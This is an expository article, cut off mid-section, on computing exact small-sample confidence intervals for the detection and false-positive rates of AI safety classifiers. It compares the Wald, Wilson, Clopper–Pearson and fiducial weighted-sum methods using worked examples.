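# Exact small-sample confidence intervals for the performance of AI safety classifiers

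## Safety classifier tests, confusion matrices and confidence intervals

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an output as harmful or harmless, sometimes by harm category (such as weapons, self-harm or defamation). Developers use these models to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes the two usual positions. A classifier applied to the user's prompt can block it before it reaches the chatbot, and a classifier applied to the output can check the finished text or follow it token by token. Some classifiers use three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe). Others combine several smaller predictions into one label. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, uses fixed rules to combine a predicted harm category with a predicted jailbreak strategy, which is the method a user tries in order to get round a model's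 restrictions.

To find out how well a classifier works, a tester runs it on items that people have already labelled and counts the right and wrong answers. Another batch of prompts from the same source would give somewhat different counts. The usual way to express this variation is a confidence interval, which is a range computed from the counts, with a stated reliability. Most of the common formulas for this range assume a large sample, but exact confidence intervals do not, which matters when a harm category has only ten or fifty test prompts.

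### The confusion matrix

The counts go into a confusion matrix, a table with the true labels on one axis and the classifier's labels on the other. In an invented example, a tester has 20 harmful prompts from one rare category and 50 harmless prompts. The classifier flags 18 of the harmful prompts and 1 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
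| Harmless | 1 (false positive) | 49 (true negatives) | 50 |
| Total | 19 | 51 | 70 |

The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true-positive rate, is the probability that the classifier flags a harmful item. Estimated from the table, it is 18/20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the probability that the classifier flags a harmless item, and its estimate is 1/50, or 2%. The true values of both rates depend on the classifier and the population of prompts.

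A classifier can do well on one of these rates and poorly on the other. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares three safety classifiers on medical queries. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, with false-positive rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint raised almost no false alarms but blocked only 46% of the harmful queries. False alarms are enough of a problem that developers act to reduce them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% for this reason, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

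Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the table it is 18/19, or 95%, but that figure needs care, because precision depends on how common harmful items are. Write $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the harmful share of all items. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the test, $\pi$ is 20/70. Suppose that in real traffic one prompt in a hundred is harmful. Out of 10,000 prompts, a classifier with the same two rates would flag 90 harmful ones and 198 harmless ones, so its precision would be 31%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73% and a precision of 5% for off-the-shelf Llama Guard when it saw only the prompt. The precision was low partly because Llama Guard's makers had trained it for different label definitions. But even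 after fine-tuning on the study's own labels, the classifiers had a precision of 46% to 49% from the prompt alone, so more than half of the interactions they blocked were safe.

A developer who can assign costs to misses and false alarms may want a single number, the expected cost per item. This is a weighted sum of cells, meaning that each cell probability is multiplied by a fixed weight and the products are added. The difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is also a weighted sum of cells.

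### Two ways to build a test set

The same table can come from two different experiments. In a fixed-count design, the tester decides in advance to collect 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Only the split within each row is then a matter of chance, and each row is a separate experiment. With two labels, the number of flagged items in a row has a binomial distribution. With three labels, the counts in the row have a multinomial distribution, which is the distribution of counts when each of $n$ independent items falls into one of several cells (the binomial is the case of two cells). So the design yields one independent multinomial per true label, and the probability of the table above is

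$$\binom{20}{18} d^{18}(1-d)^{2} \times \binom{50}{1} f\,(1-f)^{49}.$$

There are two unknowns, $d$ and $f$. Curated benchmarks are usually closest to this design, since their makers choose the mix.

In a mixed-sample design, the tester draws 70 items from a source such as a log of user traffic and labels them afterwards. Here 20 are harmful, but another draw might have contained 13 or 26. All four cell counts now follow a single multinomial distribution with $n = 70$, and $\pi$ becomes a third unknown because the sample also carries information about it.

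The difference matters little for the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Given that a test set contains 20 harmful items, the number that the classifier flags is binomial with $n = 20$ under either design. If a method's intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time for each possible number of harmful items, they also do so on average over those numbers.

Accuracy and precision depend on the test design. In a mixed sample, accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, is a single proportion, here 67 successes in 70 trials. In a fixed-count test it is $\tfrac{20}{70}d + \tfrac{50}{70}(1-f)$, a weighted sum of two separate proportions, with weights that reflect only the tester's choice of mix. A mixed sample estimates precision directly, but a fixed-count test can estimate precision in real traffic only with a value of $\pi$ from another source.

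The central method, from Batterton, Schubert and Warr's *Exact Confidence Intervals for Linear Combinations of Multinomial Probabilities* (2021), gives an interval for a weighted sum of all the cell probabilities in $K$ independent multinomials, each with a fixed sample size. They wanted to compare diagnostic tests on 64 kidney-transplant patients, who fell into three classes of 14, 18 and 32. A mixed sample, where only the total is fixed, fits the same framework with $K = 1$, but the detection rate is then one cell probability divided by the sum of two, which is not a weighted sum. The choice of interval therefore depends on how the test set was collected.

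### Coverage and exactness

Suppose the true detection rate is 0.90. A tester draws 20 harmful prompts, computes an interval, then draws 20 new ones and does it again, without end. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain 0.90. Nobody has to run this experiment, because there are only 21 possible results, from 0 flagged to 20 flagged. One marks the results whose interval contains the true value and adds up their probabilities. In symbols, for a true value $\theta$ and an interval from $L(y)$ to $U(y)$ after result $y$, the coverage is

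$$c(\theta) = \sum_{y} \mathbf{1}\{L(y) \le \theta \le U(y)\}\; P(y \mid \theta).$$

The textbook 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard error $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With 20 prompts and a true rate of 0.90, the interval contains the true rate if the classifier flags 14 to 19 prompts. If it flags all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. This happens with probability $0.90^{20}$, or about 12%. The interval also excludes the true rate in the rare case that the classifier flags 13 or fewer, so the coverage is 87.6%.

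The 95% in a 95% interval is the confidence level, the coverage that the method is designed to achieve. The Wald interval is a large-sample interval, so its coverage approaches the confidence level only as the test set grows, and sometimes slowly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals of this type averaged 92.5% across those accuracies, so it was lower than 92.5% for some of them.

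An exact interval has coverage of at least the stated level for every possible true value and every sample size. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case because the tester doesn't know the true value. Batterton and colleagues use the standard term, confidence coefficient, for the lowest coverage across all possible true values. The name "exact" is slightly misleading. Counts are whole numbers, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes, and a method whose coverage never falls below 95% will usually have coverage above 95%, which makes its intervals wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulatory authorities still require exact intervals. It also gives a reason to take exactness seriously for counts in particular, which is that the binomial is often a true description of how the data arose, while most statistical models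 are approximations.

If an exact method is used to compute 95% intervals for many test sets, at least 95% of those intervals will contain the true value in the long run. This does not mean that a particular interval, say 70% to 98%, has a 95% probability of containing the true detection rate. Calculating that probability from the data requires a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before the test. An interval with that meaning is a Bayesian credible interval, and Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly confuse the two. The 95% figure also accounts only for chance in which test cases were drawn.

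### Which count has to be large

A test set of several thousand prompts can still be a small sample for estimating the detection rate, because only prompts in the class of interest count. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data*, uses an example with 2,000 texts, of which 300 belong to that class, so $n$ is 300 for the detection rate. With an estimate of 0.88, the Wilson interval (an approximate method that behaves much better than Wald) runs from 0.838 to 0.912. With only 30 texts in the class, it would run from 0.719 to 0.955, however many texts were outside the class.

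Dividing a benchmark into harm categories has the same effect. If the 20 harmful prompts in the invented example were part of a benchmark of 5,000, the interval for their category would still be based on only 20 prompts. A tester cannot gain precision by treating all 5,000 as one sample because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, items from different sub-tasks are not drawn from the same distribution.

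For rare events, even $n$ is the wrong number to look at. Divide the standard error of a proportion by the proportion itself:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

The relative error depends on $np$, the expected number of events. In the medical comparison, Llama Guard's 6.4% false-positive rate came from 64 blocked queries, which implies about 1,000 harmless queries in total. ShieldGemma's 1.3% must then be about 13 blocked queries, so its relative standard error is about 28% even with 1,000 queries. In the invented example, which has a single false alarm, the standard error is about as large as the estimate. The same applies to a high detection rate, where the rare events are the misses.

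Reported scores can be based on very few events without showing it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists results by harm category to two decimals. In the disinformation category, ARBITER scores 98.85 and LR-Guard scores 100.00. The paper's main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. If these are also F1 scores, 98.85 matches a model that detects 43 of 44 harmful prompts with no false alarms (86/87), in which case the two models would differ by one prompt.

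### Fiducial intervals

The exact interval of 2021 comes from fiducial inference, an idea with a troubled history. In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) wanted to draw conclusions about an unknown parameter without assuming a prior distribution for it. He looked for the parameter values that would make the observed result extreme. In his example, four pairs of observations show a correlation of 0.99. If the true correlation were 0.765, a sample value that high would occur only once in 20 samples, so 0.765 is the "fiducial 5 per cent" value. Over many samples, the true correlation will lie below the value found this way 5% of the time.

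This is sound as a statement about long-run frequencies, and Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, judges the original version almost indistinguishable from the confidence intervals that Jerzy Neyman proposed a few years later. The dispute arose because Fisher also read the result as a probability distribution for the parameter, given the observed data. Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, explains that this reading assumes a quantity whose distribution is known before the data arrive will keep that distribution afterwards, which ordinary probability theory does not justify. Fisher's attempts to extend the idea to several parameters were less successful. Zabell shows that even in a simple case, a fiducial distribution for a mean $\mu$ does not in general give limits for $\mu^2$ with the right coverage. He calls the whole theory Fisher's "one great failure",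 though Dawid records a revival of interest in recent years.

Readers can use a fiducial interval without settling these questions. An interval method is a rule that turns each possible table of counts into two endpoints, and the coverage formula above depends only on those endpoints and the probabilities of the tables. A reader who thinks fiducial probability is nonsense can therefore still check the coverage. But the history shows that the coverage needs a proof, particularly when several cell probabilities are unknown. Fisher's 1930 argument applied only to continuous measurements. For counts, the exact statement becomes an inequality, which is why exact intervals guarantee "at least 95%" coverage.

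*The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gave the inequality version for a single proportion, such as a detection rate. But an expected cost is a weighted sum over several cells, and precision is a ratio with a random denominator. Which of the metrics reported for safety classifiers already have an exact interval, and which need a new one?

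## Intervals for detection rate and false-positive rate

For a fixed number of test items with the relevant true label, the detection rate and the false-positive rate are each a single binomial proportion. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, is exact for a single proportion, and the 2021 method gives the same limits.

### Reducing the table to one proportion

In a fixed-count test, this holds by design. A mixed sample needs one more step. Let $m$ be the number of harmful items that happened to turn up and $x$ the number of those that the classifier flagged. A random item is harmful and flagged with probability $\pi d$, and harmful and missed with probability $\pi(1-d)$. Dividing the probability of both counts by the probability of getting $m$ harmful items gives

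$$P(x \mid m) = \frac{m!}{x!\,(m-x)!}\cdot\frac{(\pi d)^x\,\big(\pi(1-d)\big)^{m-x}}{\pi^m} = \binom{m}{x} d^x (1-d)^{m-x}.$$

The harmful share $\pi$ cancels, so an interval for the detection rate needs only the harmful row of the confusion matrix, and one for the false-positive rate needs only the harmless row.

The method of Batterton and colleagues starts from a weighted sum $L$ of cell probabilities. Many different sets of cell probabilities can give the same $L$, so the method searches for the least favourable set. This search, described in the next section, is most of the method's work. The detection rate needs no search, because $L$ equals $d$ when the "harmful and flagged" cell has a weight of 1 and every other cell has a weight of 0. The probability of seeing $x$ or more flags then depends only on $d$ and rises with it. The lower limit is the value of $d$ at which that probability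 equals $\alpha/2$, which is Clopper and Pearson's equation. The upper limit is the value at which the probability of $x$ or fewer flags equals $\alpha/2$. Batterton and colleagues name Clopper–Pearson as possibly the best-known use of the fiducial argument, though they do not spell out this reduction.

The same reasoning applies to any sum of cells with weights 0 and 1 within one true label. Suppose a classifier has the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, and the tester counts either of the last two as a flag. The three counts are multinomial, but the sum of two of them is binomial, so Clopper–Pearson still applies. It also applies after rescaling if the weights take only two values. For example, if a miss has a loss of 10 and a detection has a loss of 0, the interval for the expected loss per harmful item is ten times the interval for the miss rate. But if "controversial" gets half credit,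 there are three different weights and the weighted sum no longer reduces to a binomial count, so Clopper–Pearson does not apply.

### Four formulas

Let $x$ be the number of flags among $n$ items with the same true label, $\hat p = x/n$, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The Wald interval from the first section is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value $p$ instead of from the estimate. It contains every $p$ for which $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving this quadratic inequality gives

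$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}.$$

The Agresti–Coull interval keeps Wilson's midpoint and puts it into the Wald formula. With $\tilde n = n + z^2$ and $\tilde p = (x+z^2/2)/\tilde n$, it is

$$\tilde p \pm z\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)/\tilde n}.$$

Since $z^2$ is close to 4, this amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using Wald.

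The Clopper–Pearson limits come from exact binomial probabilities. If $X$ is the number of flags in a new test of $n$ items, the limits solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

If $x=0$ the lower limit is 0, and if $x=n$ the upper limit is 1. Nobody has to solve these equations by trial and error, because a binomial tail probability is equal to a probability under a beta distribution (a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1). Writing $B(q; a, b)$ for the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$,

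$$p_L = B(\alpha/2;\; x,\; n-x+1), \qquad p_U = B(1-\alpha/2;\; x+1,\; n-x).$$

For 18 flags out of 20, the Clopper–Pearson limits are $B(0.025; 18, 3) = 0.683$ and $B(0.975; 19, 2) = 0.988$. If the true detection rate were 68.3%, only 2.5% of test sets would produce 18 or more flags, and if it were 98.8%, only 2.5% would produce 18 or fewer. Standard statistical packages calculate both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, so neither is harder to use than Wald.

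The table below applies the four formulas to the invented example from the first section (18 of 20 harmful prompts flagged, 1 of 50 harmless prompts flagged) and to two tests with no errors.

| 95% interval | 18 of 20 detected | 1 of 50 false alarms | 20 of 20 detected | 0 of 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 83.9% to 100% | 0% to 3.7% |
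| Agresti–Coull | 68.7% to 98.4% | −0.6% to 11.5% | 81.0% to 102.9% | −0.7% to 4.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 83.2% to 100% | 0% to 3.6% |

When the Wald interval extends below 0% or above 100%, software can cut it off at that bound. The bigger problem is that the limit at the other end can be too close to the observed rate. For 1 false alarm in 50, the Wald upper limit is 5.9%, while the other three methods give upper limits between 10.5% and 11.5%. A developer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 6% would conclude from the Wald interval that the classifier qualifies, even though the data are compatible with a rate well above 6%.

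### Tests without errors

A perfect score reduces the Wald interval to a point, and Bowyer and colleagues show this happening with real results on a 20-question benchmark of tool use. Bootstrapping also reduces the interval to a point, because it draws new samples from the observed results, and if those are all successes, every new sample is perfect as well.

The exact limit is easy to derive here. If the true detection rate is $p$, a perfect score on $n$ prompts has probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

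$$p_L = 0.025^{1/n},$$

which is 83.2% for 20 prompts and 69.2% for 10. So a classifier with a perfect score on ten prompts may still miss three harmful prompts in ten. In the disinformation category mentioned earlier, LR-Guard scored 100.00. If that category had 44 harmful prompts, as the score of the other model suggests, the lower limit for LR-Guard's detection rate is 92%.

If a classifier raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless prompts, the upper limit for its false-positive rate is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, or roughly $3.7/n$ when $n$ is large. With 100 prompts, the limit is 3.6%. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 36,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily.

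### Simulations of coverage

The average coverage of 92.5% cited in the first section comes from an experiment that Bowyer and colleagues ran on five kinds of interval: Wald, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each accuracy they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated the procedure five times. The coverage of the Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of the stated confidence level, and these intervals were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level even for the smallest datasets.

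Part of the Bayesian result follows from the simulation design. When true values come from a uniform distribution, a credible interval based on a uniform prior has the right average coverage by construction (an appendix reports results for other distributions). The simulation also provides little evidence about good safety classifiers, since only about one in twenty simulated accuracies was above 95%.

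Anglin chose conditions closer to those of a safety test, with true rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and sample sizes from 10 to 250. For rates of 0.7 or less and samples under 50, the coverage of the Wald interval was often around 92.5%. At high rates it was often below 90%, and in some cases it was 60% or lower. Perfect scores cause most of the low coverage at high rates. A classifier with a true detection rate of 95% gets a perfect score on ten prompts 60% of the time, and each perfect score produces an interval of zero width that excludes the true rate. The coverage is therefore 40% with ten prompts, and it rises to 64% with 20.

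In Anglin's experiment, the basic percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at a true rate of 0.95. Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson all did much better, but only Clopper–Pearson always had at least 95% coverage. Anglin considers all three reasonable and prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simple.

Both experiments are good evidence against using the Wald interval for small tests. They can't settle the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, because that depends on whether 95% should be the average coverage or the minimum.

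### Is the exact interval too wide?

With 20 prompts and a true detection rate of 90%, coverage is 87.6% for Wald, 95.7% for Wilson and Agresti–Coull, and 98.9% for Clopper–Pearson. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, explain why Clopper–Pearson's coverage is so far above 95%. An interval can miss the true rate by lying entirely above it or entirely below it, and Clopper–Pearson limits the probability of each error to 2.5%. With 20 prompts, the highest possible lower limit is 83.2%, which comes from a perfect score. If the true rate is higher than that, no interval can lie above it, so coverage is at least 97.5%. With five prompts or fewer, coverage is at least 97.5% for every possible rate.

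Excess coverage makes an interval wider. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* calculates that the Clopper–Pearson interval is longer on average than the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals by about $1/n$, or two percentage points for 50 prompts, almost regardless of the true rate. The same holds for the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior favours rates near 0 and 1. For an expected length of five percentage points, a tester needs about 40 more prompts with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys.

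Many statisticians think the Clopper–Pearson guarantee doesn't justify the wider intervals. Agresti and Coull recommended the Wilson interval in 1998, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), quoted in Thulin and Zwanzig's *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions* (2017), called Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" but made an exception for users who insist on the guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues also find it too wide and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for evaluations of language models. The usual argument is that people understand "95%" as a long-run average over the problems they work on. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) argues this for recall, another name for the detection rate, saying that correct average coverage is preferable to a guaranteed minimum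 in some applications.

Defenders of exact intervals reply that a classifier has one unknown true rate, not an average one, and an approximate interval may perform badly at that rate. They also consider overconfidence a worse mistake than excessive caution, which is a natural view for a safety test. Agresti and Min note that legal or regulatory requirements sometimes determine which kind of interval is used. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals in submissions for AI-enabled medical devices.

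Approximate intervals usually have their worst coverage when the true rate is near 0 or 1. These regions matter for safety classifiers, which aim for detection rates near 1 and false-positive rates near 0, although critics of exact methods have argued that the regions are often uninteresting. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* finds that with 250 items, the minimum coverage for true rates between 1% and 99% is about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. Even with 2,000 items, neither Jeffreys nor Wilson has a minimum above 94%. Raising an approximate interval's nominal confidence level until its minimum coverage reaches 95% generally gives a worse interval than Clopper–Pearson. In one example with a true rate of 50%, the Jeffreys interval adjusted this way needs 186 more observations than Clopper–Pearson for the same expected length.

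The direction of the failures near the edge makes them less alarming. With 20 prompts and a true detection rate of 99.2%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only if the classifier gets a perfect score, so its coverage is 85.2%. It usually fails after a single miss, when the interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%, just below the true rate. The tester then slightly underrates an excellent classifier. This would matter to someone trying to show that the classifier falls short of 99.2%, but it does not make an unsafe classifier look safe. Wilson is therefore a defensible choice for a table of results by harm category, and Clopper–Pearson improves on it only modestly. The case for an exact method is stronger when a decision depends on one particular limit of the interval.

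### Mid-P and average-coverage adjustments

There are ways to keep the binomial probabilities of Clopper–Pearson and give up some of its caution. The mid-P interval counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail:

$$P(X > x \mid p_L) + \tfrac12 P(X = x \mid p_L) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad P(X < x \mid p_U) + \tfrac12 P(X = x \mid p_U) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

For 18 of 20, this method gives 70.7% to 98.3%, and for 1 of 50 it gives 0.1% to 9.5%. It no longer guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Agresti and Min report that it tended to be somewhat conservative in evaluations on various problems. They suggest it for users who want coverage near 95% and would rather be slightly above than below.

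In *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2012) calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval but replaces $\alpha$ with a larger $\alpha'$, chosen so that the average coverage over some distribution of true rates is 95%. With a uniform distribution and 20 items, $\alpha'$ is 0.0995, so the adjusted 95% interval is in effect a 90% Clopper–Pearson interval. For 18 of 20, it runs from 71.7% to 98.2%. The adjustment shrinks as the number of items grows, and with 100 items $\alpha'$ is 0.0692.

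The adjusted interval's coverage is always at least $1-\alpha'$, about 90% in this case. But when the true detection rate is above 86.1%, only one kind of error is possible, by the argument of Agresti and Min. The adjusted interval keeps the probability of that error just under 5%, so its coverage is still at least 95% for all of those rates. However, the tester cannot know in advance that the rate is above 86.1%.

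The result also depends on the distribution used for averaging. If the tester expects a rate near 0 or 1, Thulin suggests a distribution that emphasises such rates, and finds that the adjusted intervals then have better coverage than Wilson intervals and are shorter. If the expectation is wrong, the coverage may be poor. Anyone who reports an adjusted interval should therefore choose the distribution before seeing the counts and state which one they used.

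### Shorter exact intervals

Some intervals with guaranteed coverage are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side even where an error on one side is impossible. Other exact methods limit only the total to 5% and divide it between the two sides to shorten the interval. Two well-known examples are the Blyth–Still interval and the Blaker interval, and the Blaker interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a perfect score on ten prompts, Agresti and Min give lower limits of 73.3% for Blyth–Still, 71.7% for Blaker and 69.2% for Clopper–Pearson. With ten items, the expected length of the Blyth–Still interval was on average 6.5% shorter than that of Clopper–Pearson across all true rates. Agresti and Min recommend such intervals over Clopper–Pearson for most uses that need a guarantee.

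Thulin and Zwanzig disagree, and they support their view with two proofs. The first shows that, for every possible count, the Clopper–Pearson interval is the shortest exact interval in which each limit is separately a valid 97.5% bound and neither limit falls when the count rises. Its width therefore results from controlling both errors separately.

Their second result is that the shorter methods behave oddly as the confidence level changes. For example, lowering the level from 95% to 92% may leave the interval unchanged instead of narrowing it. With between 7 and 100 items, the Blaker interval can behave this way at virtually all commonly used confidence levels. In an example with a related distribution, the Blaker interval became slightly wider when two observations were added and the estimated proportion stayed the same. These oddities would rarely change a conclusion about a classifier.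 The loss of separate control is more serious, because the lower limit of a 95% Blaker interval is not necessarily a 97.5% lower bound, and readers of safety reports often look only at that limit.

### One-sided bounds for safety claims

Safety claims often limit a rate on only one side, for example that the classifier detects at least 85% of harmful prompts, or that it blocks at most 3% of harmless ones. For these claims, the tester can put the whole 5% error probability into one tail. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound solves the same equation as before, with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/2$.

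| Result | Limit of the two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 detected | at least 68.3% | at least 71.7% |
| 20 of 20 detected | at least 83.2% | at least 86.1% |
| 1 of 50 false alarms | at most 10.6% | at most 9.1% |
| 0 of 100 false alarms | at most 3.6% | at most 3.0% |

With 20 detections out of 20, the one-sided bound supports a claim that the detection rate is at least 85%, but the two-sided interval does not, because each of its ends is a bound at a higher confidence level, 97.5%.

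Approximate methods are harder to defend for one-sided bounds. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* omits the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds from its comparison because earlier work had found them so poor. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) points out that Wilson's coverage looks better in the usual two-sided plots than in plots for a single end. For 20 detections out of 20, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound is 88.1%, two percentage points higher than the exact one. If the true detection rate is 88%, the classifier will get a perfect score in 7.8% of tests, and each time the Wilson bound will be above the true rate. A 95% bound should make this error in at most 5% of tests, as the exact bound does. The exact method also loses less precision here, since its bound is about $1/(2n)$ farther from the true rate than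 good approximate bounds are.

Agresti and Min note that regulators already use single bounds in some clinical trials, where the sponsor compares one limit with a value set in advance. Safety testers likewise need to decide whether to report an upper or a lower bound before they see the counts. If they decide afterwards, they can be wrong in either direction, and the risk of a false statement may be as high as 10% instead of 5%.

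## How the exact fiducial interval for a weighted sum is built

The detection rate and the false-positive rate each depend on a single row of the confusion matrix. Testers who want one number for a whole classifier usually combine rows. A combination of two proportions is generally not a proportion, so the Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply. The method of Batterton and colleagues works for any weighted sum of cells.

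### Writing a metric as weights

The first step is to give every cell a weight. For example, the Youden index is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, $J = d - f$. Its weights are 1 for the cell "harmful and flagged", −1 for "harmless and flagged", and 0 for the other two.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this index when the classifier is a judge, a model that labels other models' responses so that developers can compare how often those models break a rule. If a share $x$ of a chatbot's responses are violations, the judge flags a share $dx + f(1-x)$ on average. If two chatbots' true shares differ by $\Delta x$, their measured shares differ by $(d-f)\,\Delta x$ on average, so an imperfect judge shrinks every true difference to $J$ times its size. For reporting, they prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of $d$ and $1-f$, which equals $(J+1)/2$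 and so ranks judges in the same order as $J$.

Which judge a developer picks can depend on the metric. On 1,000 responses with 83 violations, one judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy and F1, but the first has a higher Youden index (0.61 against 0.49).

The table gives the weights for five metrics. Here $H$ is the number of harm categories, $t_h$ is category $h$'s share of harmful traffic, $\pi$ is the harmful share of all traffic, and $c_M$ and $c_F$ are the penalties for a miss and a false alarm.

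| Metric | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Youden index | flagged 1, missed 0 | flagged −1, not flagged 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | flagged ½, missed 0 | flagged 0, not flagged ½ |
| Detection rate averaged over harm categories | flagged $1/H$, missed 0, in every category | 0 |
| Detection rate weighted by traffic | flagged $t_h$, missed 0, in category $h$ | 0 |
| Expected misclassification cost | flagged 0, missed $\pi c_M$ | flagged $(1-\pi)c_F$, not flagged 0 |

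For the two averages over harm categories, each category is a separate row with its own sample size. A classifier with more than two labels has more cells per row, and the label "controversial" can get half credit.

The tester has to know the weights, including the traffic shares, before looking at the counts. If the tester estimates $t_h$ or $\pi$ from the same sample, the metric contains a product of two unknowns and is no longer a weighted sum. Precision and F1 are not weighted sums either, because both are ratios.

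The rows must also be independent and have fixed sizes, as in a fixed-count test. For a mixed sample, the tester can treat the row totals as given, as for a single rate.

### Many sets of rates, one value of the metric

In general there are $K$ rows. Row $k$ has $n_k$ items, and an item in it falls into cell $m$ with probability $p_{m,k}$. The metric and its estimate are

$$L = \mathbf{p}'\mathbf{w} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m} w_{m,k}\,p_{m,k}, \qquad Y = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m} w_{m,k}\,\frac{X_{m,k}}{n_k},$$

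where $X_{m,k}$ is the count in the cell and $\mathbf{p}'\mathbf{w}$ is shorthand for the double sum. The estimate $Y$ is just the metric computed from the observed proportions.

Batterton and colleagues start from the same two tail equations as Clopper and Pearson, now written for $Y$. After an observed value $y$, the limits should solve

$$P(Y \ge y \mid L_L) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad P(Y \le y \mid L_U) = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

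These equations have definite solutions for a single proportion but not for a weighted sum, because the value of $L$ doesn't determine the probability of any test result. A Youden index of 0.8 can mean a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, or 80% and 0%, or any other pair with the same difference. The table shows the probability of a test without errors under three such pairs.

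| True rates, all with $J = 0.8$ | 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts | 20 harmful and 50 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ = 100%, $f$ = 20% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| $d$ = 90%, $f$ = 10% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| $d$ = 80%, $f$ = 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Once $J$ is fixed, one rate remains free. It is a nuisance parameter, which the tester isn't interested in here but needs in order to calculate a tail probability. With five harm categories there are four such parameters, and with three labels in each of three rows there are five. An earlier thesis on the same problem, Batterton's *Statistical Inference on Optimal Points to Evaluate Multi-State Classification Systems* (2014), plots the tail probability against the metric for many sets of cell probabilities. The points form a band instead of a curve, so a horizontal line at $\alpha/2$ crosses it over a range of metric values.

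### The two bounds

The solution is to use the edge of the band, which is the most cautious choice. For each candidate value $L$, the method takes the largest tail probability that any permitted set of cell probabilities can produce:

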